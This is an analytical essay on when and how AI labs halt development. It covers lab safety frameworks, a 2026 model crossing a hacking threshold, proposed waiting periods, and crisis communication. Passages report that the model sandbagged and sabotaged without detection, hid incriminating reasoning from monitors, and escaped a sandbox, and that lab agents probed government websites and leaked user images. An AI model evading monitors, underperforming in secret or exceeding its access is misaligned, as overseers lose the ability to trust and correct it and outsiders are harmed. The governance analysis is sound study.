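Critics have disputed the decision ever since. The participants were 63 on average, while many women start hormones around 50 to relieve symptoms, and the trial stopped before enough of the younger participants had fallen ill to judge their risk well. Once the investigators adjusted for repeated checks and multiple outcomes, the breast cancer result was also compatible with no effect. Defenders reply that the participants were healthy women taking a drug to prevent disease, so even a small net harm was a good reason to stop. Follow-up over about 20 years continued to find more breast cancer in the hormone group. The board was probably right to stop the trial to protect the participants, even though this left the risk for younger women less certain.

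This dispute has been about what the evidence meant, and hardly about the board's right to recommend a stop. That supports the claim that rules agreed in advance make a halt easier to accept. But in a trial, researchers count agreed outcomes in two comparable groups, and nobody has an equivalent measure of whether a model is about to escape control. Labs could more easily copy the board's composition and its lower standard of proof for harm.

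### What the labs' frameworks require

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the version that applied when the company assessed Astra, has the clearer trigger. It covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. If a model reaches the "Critical" threshold in any of these areas, OpenAI must "halt further development" until the company has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. For hacking, a model is Critical if, without step-by-step human help, it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

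The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* makes a halt depend partly on competitors. Its main commitments apply to "highly capable" models. A model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress.

| | OpenAI, April 2025 | Anthropic, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
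| What requires a halt or delay | A model is Critical and OpenAI has not specified adequate safeguards | A highly capable model lacks a strong safety case and Anthropic has a clear lead, or its safeguards are weaker than those of rivals who all have strong ones |
| Who decides | Company leaders, advised by an internal Safety Advisory Group and overseen by a board committee | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who runs the policy |
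| If rivals go ahead without comparable safeguards | OpenAI may lower its own requirements, but must stay more protective than the rival | No commitment to delay if the rivals are close behind |

Both companies limit the use of the rival clause. To use it, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, conclude that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and announce the change. At Anthropic, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve a risk report if rivals' behaviour plays a major role in the decision to continue.

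Anthropic's gap is still large, because the company expects to have close rivals with weak safeguards. It also says in its policy that it "would strongly consider pausing" in cases its commitments don't cover. That is a statement of intent, so an employee who thought Anthropic should stop would have trouble showing that it had broken a rule.

### How the promises changed

Anthropic's first policy, in September 2023, was stricter. It required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. The policy made an exception for extreme emergencies, such as reckless development by a rogue state.

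Anthropic revised the details long before it dropped the main promise. In October 2024 it extended the interval between major assessments from three months to six, after completing one round three days late. It also decided that a model able to copy itself and survive independently would trigger further study instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards. In March 2025 it abandoned a commitment to define tests for the next safety level before its models reached the current one. Two months later it narrowed its security standard to exclude protection against sophisticated insiders. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some were sensible, since rushing can make tests worse, but every change made the policy easier to satisfy.

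The rewrite of 24 February 2026 removed the general commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) explained that its thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't prove that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic added that it might be unable to meet its highest security standards alone, and that if a careful lab paused by itself, the least careful ones could set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports an executive's view that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

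Critics thought Anthropic had broken a promise. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, noted that some observers now considered all such commitments by labs worthless. In the forum discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky acknowledged that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A critic replied that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, often when asked directly whether the company kept its word.

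The company's point about competition is reasonable, but competition was predictable in 2023, and the promise mattered because keeping it might hurt the company. Anthropic was at least open about the change, and made it before it had a model that would have required it to act on the promise. In April 2026 it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit, but every company has that freedom, and a pre-commitment is meant to give some of it up.

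OpenAI's rule changed in a less obvious way. In its first framework, published in December 2023, OpenAI promised to continue developing a model only if the risk remaining after safeguards was "high" or lower. The 2025 version still requires sufficient safeguards during development, but it makes the halt depend on whether OpenAI has specified a standard, which the company can do by itself. The 2025 version also added the clause on rivals. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI employee, complained at the time that the company had quietly dropped a promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models (those given extra training for a particular purpose).

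### Astra reaches the threshold

Astra was the first model to test OpenAI's Critical rule. The table combines the company's announcements from August and September 2026.

| Date | What OpenAI concluded | What happened to the work |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | It could not rule out that Astra was Critical | It paused Astra work that did not meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | The evidence was still preliminary | Some training and testing continued, but much remained paused |
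| 28 August | New requirements for its largest training were in place | It restarted a large run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | Astra was Critical, and its safeguards were sufficient | It prepared a release with limits on advanced hacking |
| 3 September | Astra was safe enough for broad use | It released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

The evidence that Astra had crossed the threshold was strong. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 newer flaws, and during that test Astra also used two that were previously unknown. With experts directing the assessment, the model also broke out of a well-defended browser and took full control of a hardened operating system.

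The framework required OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI never announced a complete halt. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a pause only for activities that fell below the company's new security bar. OpenAI could argue that this satisfied the rule, because work that met the bar already had the necessary safeguards. It also acted while still unsure about Astra instead of waiting for proof.

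That defence is plausible, but OpenAI set the standard, decided which work met it and judged whether it was strict enough. OpenAI described many safeguards in its announcements but did not identify a written Critical standard or the date it had adopted one. It confirmed that Astra was Critical and declared the safeguards sufficient on the same day. OpenAI never publicly accepted that it had a Critical model without adequate protection, so the condition for a full halt was never formally met. A reader of the framework in 2025 could reasonably have expected something closer to a complete stop.

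OpenAI did have evidence that the safeguards worked. In tests that tried to trick the models into giving forbidden hacking help, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also recreated the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the test behind the Hugging Face attack, and planted tempting targets nearby. Without its usual safeguards, Sol tried to reach the targets in 56% of trials, while Astra never did.

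Monitoring was weaker. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controlled its written reasoning better than Sol and was less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers pushed it to evade their monitors, it could deliberately underperform on tests without being detected, and it sometimes carried out sabotage undetected. OpenAI stressed that the conditions were artificial and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions overall. Still, OpenAI's rule for pausing suspicious activity depends on those monitors detecting it.

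The timing of the framework's revision also weakened the commitment. In 2025 OpenAI had expected to update the document before any model became Critical, but it announced a rewrite only on 18 August, after the first warnings about Astra. Kanchwala reported in *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* that the company said its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023. OpenAI mentioned no revised framework when it approved and released Astra two weeks later. Rewriting a rule when a model may already trigger it gives up the main advantage of deciding in advance, because the people rewriting it know exactly which project it will affect. The timing doesn't prove bad faith, and the new version may well be stricter.

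### Moving the trigger outside the company

Using outside assessors would be one way to stop labs from judging their own work. OpenAI announced on 16 November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring from inside the company. This gives outsiders some of the access that a trial's monitoring board has. To do the board's whole job, they would also need an agreed boundary and a duty to recommend a stop when a model crossed it.

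In June 2026 Dario Amodei called for binding tests of frontier models, based on aircraft regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he opposed a general pause but proposed a law covering risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators and limits on the pace of development. The government would have the final say, with the power to block a release, or training and use inside a lab, through a defined administrative process.

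Under the plan's most specific trigger, a lab would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable frontier model to improve future ones, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Nobody would have to prove that the model was dangerous, but someone would have to decide whether it was "significantly" more capable, which is an easier question than whether it might escape control.

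Anthropic voluntarily adopted a wait of only 14 days, as an experiment. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) described the difference as a sign of pressure from investors. Anthropic had gone public that month. Amodei said the company might lengthen the wait. The company also delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and promised a longer delay if its safety work wasn't ready.

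A waiting period delays progress by less than its full length, because researchers keep working with the previous model. Suppose, for illustration, that a new model would let them work 1.5 times as fast. In a 60-day wait, they do what would have taken 40 days with the new model, so the wait delays them by 20 days. These delays add up over several generations of models.

Two analyses published within days of the essay estimated the total effect. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) covers the arrival of superintelligence, and *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) covers two earlier milestones.

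| Waiting period | Delay to superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | Delay to full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 37 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 days, or 60–90 days for Lifland | 126 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

The estimates are not independent, because Gould and Bostock used a model built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group Lifland writes for. Lifland also stressed how uncertain they were, and assumed that labs would apply the wait to every small improvement. Even so, the estimated delays fall well short of the "extra year or two" that Amodei had hoped for in September. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Häggström (2026) considered the 14-day offer hopelessly inadequate and wanted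 development to stop. Lifland was more positive, partly because even a short wait lets a lab practise the procedure.

Congress could also set a much stricter trigger. *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) describes a bill planned by Representative Ro Khanna that would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, with criminal penalties. Labs would have to wait for permission, instead of continuing until someone objects as they usually do. Research could stay stopped indefinitely if the government never agreed on the safeguards.

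A common objection is that rules like these protect the companies that propose them. The Patriot Post's *Amodei Says, ‘Regulate Me, Please!’* (2026) asks who would benefit most from Amodei's plan. Amodei acknowledged in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that critics had accused Anthropic of regulatory capture, or shaping rules for its own benefit. The objection is strongest against mandatory audits and embedded evaluators, because a company worth a trillion dollars can pay for them far more easily than a start-up can. An agency that relied on the leading labs for expertise might also design its tests around their methods.

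It is weaker against the waiting period, which would mostly constrain whichever lab was ahead and give others time to catch up. Amodei also wants to let states pass stricter laws and to keep companies liable for harm even when they follow the rules. A company seeking only protection would have little reason to ask for either. Mowshowitz (2026) supports both positions in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, while criticising much else in the plan. Congress could reduce the remaining advantage by exempting developers whose models are well behind the frontier, and Anthropic's own policy recommends avoiding unnecessary burdens on smaller developers.

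## What to tell staff, partners and the public

A halt or a dismissal at a lab lasts only if enough people go along with it, including employees who can quit and partners who supply money and computing power. Most of them have to decide without having seen the evidence. What they hear in the first day or two affects whether they wait for the facts or side with whoever objects most loudly.

### Why explanations help

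Psychologists call how fair people think a decision-making process is "procedural justice". They distinguish it from the fairness of the outcome and from "informational justice", which is whether those in charge gave honest and adequate reasons. Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues combined 183 studies and found that each of the three adds to people's overall sense of fairness.

Process matters most to people who dislike the result, so Brockner and Wiesenfeld argued in *An integrative framework* (1996) that researchers shouldn't study process and outcome separately. *To justify or excuse* (2003) combined 54 samples and found that explanations strongly affected how fair people judged a decision to be and whether they cooperated, retaliated or withdrew. Explanations helped more when the outcome was unfavourable.

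Excuses, in which people say they had little choice, also worked better than justifications, in which they accept responsibility and argue that the decision was right. This favours a lab that halts work under a rule it adopted earlier, because it can truthfully tell staff that the rule required the halt. OpenAI's directors had no such rule in 2023, so they needed a good justification.

Most of this research concerns ordinary workplace decisions, where no outside company is offering the whole staff new jobs. Bobocel and Gosse's *Procedural Justice* also reviews newer work that questions whether a fair process always helps. So a good explanation probably makes a revolt less likely, but nobody has measured the size of this effect at an AI lab.

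### Announcing bad news first

Halts at labs often follow an embarrassing discovery, so the lab must also decide whether to announce it before someone else does. Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of announcing first, which researchers call "stealing thunder", in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*. They ran six experiments with 1,573 students. In the main experiment, students read about a fictional politician whose team had accepted money from a banned donor, and rated his trustworthiness from 1 to 9. His average rating was 3.8 when an official committee revealed the donation and 4.8 when he revealed it himself. It rose to 5.6 if he also explained why he was coming forward, and to 5.7 if he explained how he had found the problem.

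Across all six experiments, confessing first had a small effect, with a correlation of 0.13 for trustworthiness and 0.09 for credibility. Who broke the news therefore accounted for less than 2% of the variation in either rating. But the added explanations increased trust without revealing anything more about the offence. This is useful in the first days of an incident, when a lab may not know what happened but can still explain how it noticed the problem and why it is speaking.

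*Weathering the crisis* (2016) found that early disclosure by a fictional politician worked when people weren't explicitly aware that the message was meant to persuade them. A lab preparing to sell shares to the public can expect more suspicion, so early disclosure may help it less.

### What people heard in November 2023

The table shows what OpenAI's directors and executives told people about Altman's dismissal.

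| When | Who spoke | What they said |
|---|---|---|
| Friday, about noon | The directors, to Altman by video call | They were dismissing him. Brockman, who chaired the board, was not on the call |
| Friday, minutes before the announcement | OpenAI, to Microsoft | The dismissal was about to become public |
| Friday afternoon | The board, to the public | Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" |
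| Soon afterwards | Sutskever, to staff | The removal was necessary to make sure OpenAI built AI that "benefits all of humanity" |
| Saturday | Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, to staff | The reason was not malfeasance, or anything to do with finance, business, safety, security or privacy. It was "a breakdown in communication" |
| Sunday evening | Shear, the new interim chief executive, on X | The reason was not a specific disagreement on safety. He didn't say what it was |
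| May 2024 | Toner, on a podcast | Several examples of Altman withholding or misrepresenting information |

Platformer's *OpenAI's alignment problem* reports that Sutskever's answer at a Saturday staff meeting suggested to some employees that the dismissal might be connected to concerns about OpenAI developing its technology too fast. Lightcap and Shear then ruled out safety as the reason. Lightcap's wording also suggested a misunderstanding, whereas Sutskever's memo had accused Altman of a pattern of lying. Platformer judged that the statements together "all but" exonerated Altman, and that the board's silence made him the hero.

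Altman, meanwhile, kept talking to people. Axios' *OpenAI’s saga highlights dangers of communication failures* (2023) noted the irony that the directors who dismissed him for a lack of candour lost their own positions partly because they communicated poorly.

The timing made matters worse. Companies often release bad news on a Friday to reduce coverage, but LegalTech News pointed out that this Friday was a slow news day before a holiday week, so OpenAI drew wide attention. In *OpenAI made 5 huge governance missteps* (MacLellan, 2023), management professor Jo-Ellen Pozner said that a Friday announcement also left no time for the conversations that might have reassured staff, and that "it just looks fishy".

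On The TED AI Show in May 2024, Toner's examples included the ChatGPT launch, inaccurate information about safety processes and Altman's failure to tell the board that he owned OpenAI's start-up fund. She said the directors had told almost nobody in advance except their lawyers, because they expected Altman to do everything he could to stop them. Altman had been back on the board for two months by then, so her explanation came too late to affect the outcome.

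### Which omissions had a good reason

The directors had good reason to keep the vote from Altman, given how quickly he organised his return. They also had some reason not to tell Microsoft beforehand, since it might have warned him. But that reason disappeared once Altman knew, and a director could have called Microsoft with a proper explanation.

Fear of a lawsuit and the need to protect sources could justify withholding some of the examples, but not all. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must show that a statement was false and that the speaker knew this or recklessly disregarded the truth. The directors knew first-hand that they had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, and McCauley knew whether she had said Toner should leave the board. Publishing either example would have carried little legal risk and exposed no source.

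The claim about Altman's departure from Y Combinator was much riskier, because Sutskever had heard it third-hand and had not checked it. Murati's account of the skipped safety review was stronger evidence, but publishing it would probably have identified her.

Lawyers and communications staff often disagree in a crisis. *How to tell the crisis* describes companies that hesitate or stay silent because they fear the consequences of what a spokesperson might say. Even a lawsuit that a company would win can be expensive. But silence did little to protect OpenAI's directors, since several eventually had to explain themselves under oath.

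The directors could have agreed on a single answer about safety without creating legal risk or exposing a source. They could also have announced who would review the decision and when Altman would have a chance to respond. Secrecy also doesn't explain why they gave Murati so little justification, because she already knew about the talk of removing him.

### What OpenAI disclosed in 2026

OpenAI communicated better about the Hugging Face attack. It announced its involvement within a day of making the connection and called its findings preliminary. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack, so OpenAI couldn't get the full benefit of breaking the news. Still, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, thanked OpenAI and wrote that he saw "no malicious intent on their part", according to TechCentral.ie.

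The Record noted that OpenAI had not disclosed what data the agent accessed, how long it had access or which software was vulnerable. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reported on 24 July that Toner and John Schulman were among those asking for more details. OpenAI promised a technical report but gave no date. When Hugging Face published a 23-page account a few days later, OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI published its full report 36 days after the first announcement.

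The table compares OpenAI's early statements with what it disclosed later.

| Early statement | Later disclosure |
|---|---|
| 21 July: one of the models involved was a "pre-release model" | 28 July: it was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release |
| 21 July: OpenAI's security team discovered the activity internally | 26 August: another team had seen warning signs in late May |
| 28 July: OpenAI had so far found no other activity of similar severity or scale | September: its agents had been involved in dozens of other incidents |
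| 26 August: the July events did not affect customer data | 25 September: in other incidents, agents had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online |

The early statements in OpenAI (2026) and the August post may all have been accurate. OpenAI limited the third statement to its "review to date", and the fourth covered only the July events. But most of the later disclosures made the problem look bigger, which gave readers reason to doubt the next reassurance. A company that is still investigating would do better to list what it hasn't examined yet.

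OpenAI warned the US agencies whose websites its agents had probed, and their public responses were calm. The SEC said that agents had accessed no nonpublic information (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). The Department of Education found no evidence of impact on its website. But part of the news again came from an outsider, Transluce, which had reported that agents apparently from OpenAI tried to hack the department's website. OpenAI had not confirmed that report.

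The users whose images leaked had more reason to worry. The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked* reports that OpenAI declined to say whether the images identified real people. *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI expected its review to take months.

OpenAI carefully defined the scope of its summer pause, saying it was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". But it did not reply when Reuters asked when the slowdown had begun, although the answer could hardly have helped an attacker. In September it said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI develops, which was sensible because people who expect further pauses are less likely to treat the next one as a scandal.

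### A plan to prepare in advance

A board or safety team could write most of its communication plan before it has any particular emergency in mind. The times below are suggested for a decision that will become public the same day.

| When | Who hears | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Days before, if possible | The proposed interim leader, an outside lawyer and a communications adviser | The evidence, and a real chance to object |
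| At the decision | The person removed, or the team whose work is stopping | The decision, the main reasons and how to respond |
| Within an hour | Senior managers and major partners | The same reasons, who is in charge and whom to call |
| Within two hours | All staff, in a live meeting | The written statement, what happens to pay and shares, and time for questions |
| Immediately afterwards | The public | The same written statement |
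| On a date given in the statement | Everyone above | What the board has learned and what it still doesn't know |

If the danger has already reached outsiders, such as a company whose systems an agent has entered, the lab should tell them before it tells anyone who doesn't need to act. A listed company must also follow US rules against giving some investors important information before others, so a partner that owns shares would have to agree to keep the information confidential or wait for the public announcement.

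The written statement should separate facts from the board's conclusions and include only facts that a named person witnessed or a document records. An outside lawyer can test each sentence by asking what evidence the board would show a court to support it. LegalTech News reports that courts in Delaware, where OpenAI's nonprofit is registered, look favourably on boards that consult competent, independent advisers. Getting advice therefore helps directors defend the decision as well as explain it.

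Details can identify a source even when the name is left out. If only three people attended a meeting, quoting from it narrows the search to three. The lawyer should go through the draft with each source to find details that could identify them, then look for a document or another witness that supports the same point. The board should also tell sources that a court may later force it to reveal them, as happened with Sutskever's memo.

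The interim leader must read the evidence and agree to defend the decision before the board announces it. This person should usually speak for the organisation most of the time. *Crisis leadership*, which analysed more than 30 crises, concluded that the chief executive should speak at the start if the organisation itself did wrong, and later if earlier statements need correcting.

The statement should also tell people how the intervention could end. For a suspended executive, that means naming who will investigate, when they will report and how the executive can answer. For a halted run, it means a restart condition. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's responders could have stopped the ExploitGym test and sent staff something this short:

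> Our monitors recorded test agents scanning the company's network. We don't yet know why. We have stopped this test and nothing else. We will restart the test when a second team has shown that the agents can't reach the network. We will send another update at noon tomorrow.

### Would the plan have worked in 2023?

Asking Murati to agree in advance would probably have helped most. The directors would have learned before Friday that she wanted Altman to stay, while they could still look for another interim leader or choose a milder step.

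An agreed statement would also have prevented Sutskever and Lightcap from giving staff conflicting explanations. It could have said that the directors no longer trusted what Altman told them, that no particular model had prompted the decision, and that outside lawyers would hear his side by a fixed date. Some employees might have waited for the result, especially if the board had suspended him rather than dismissed him. Explanations may have only a modest effect on trust, but that effect matters most in the first hours, when persuading two or three senior people to wait can lead others to wait too.

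The plan could not have removed the financial motives. Employees were expecting a lucrative share sale, and Microsoft had its own reasons to offer them jobs. A statement also could not make up for the missing inquiry.

The examples that were safest to publish were not very dramatic. An employee who heard that Altman had launched ChatGPT without telling the board might well have thought this a poor reason to fire him, especially since the launch had been so successful. Murati's account of the safety review was more serious, but the directors would have needed her consent to use it.

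Platformer argued that the board would have lost to Altman even if it had communicated well. Altman may have ended up running the company either way, but the board probably lost faster because it gave potential supporters almost nothing they could repeat in its defense.

### Advance notice and dangerous details

The main objection to telling people early is that it gives the target time to organise. The plan limits this risk by telling very few people before the decision. If each person who knows has an independent 5% chance of leaking, the chance of a leak is about 23% with five people and 64% with 20. The board should therefore choose its interim leader carefully and tell partners only after the vote.

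This secrecy conflicts with a fair process, which would normally let people answer accusations before a decision. A paid suspension followed by a hearing is a reasonable compromise. A suspended leader or their allies can still campaign for the leader's return, as Demoulas's allies did at Market Basket in 2025. But the board can give them less to campaign about by setting an early hearing date and keeping to it.

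A detailed explanation can also help people do harm. If a lab describes how an agent broke out of its sandbox, attackers may copy the method before anyone has fixed the flaw. In July 2026, OpenAI sensibly reported such a flaw to the software's maker, left the product's name out of its first public statement, and named it a week later. A lab that halts a model because the model can help someone make a biological weapon should never publish the method, but it can show the evidence to a regulator or to outside assessors with suitable security clearance.

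Managers can misuse this argument to hide embarrassing facts. The date of the first warning, the number of organisations affected and the name of whoever approved a restart would rarely help an attacker. If publishing a detail would only enable people to criticise the company, the statement should include it.
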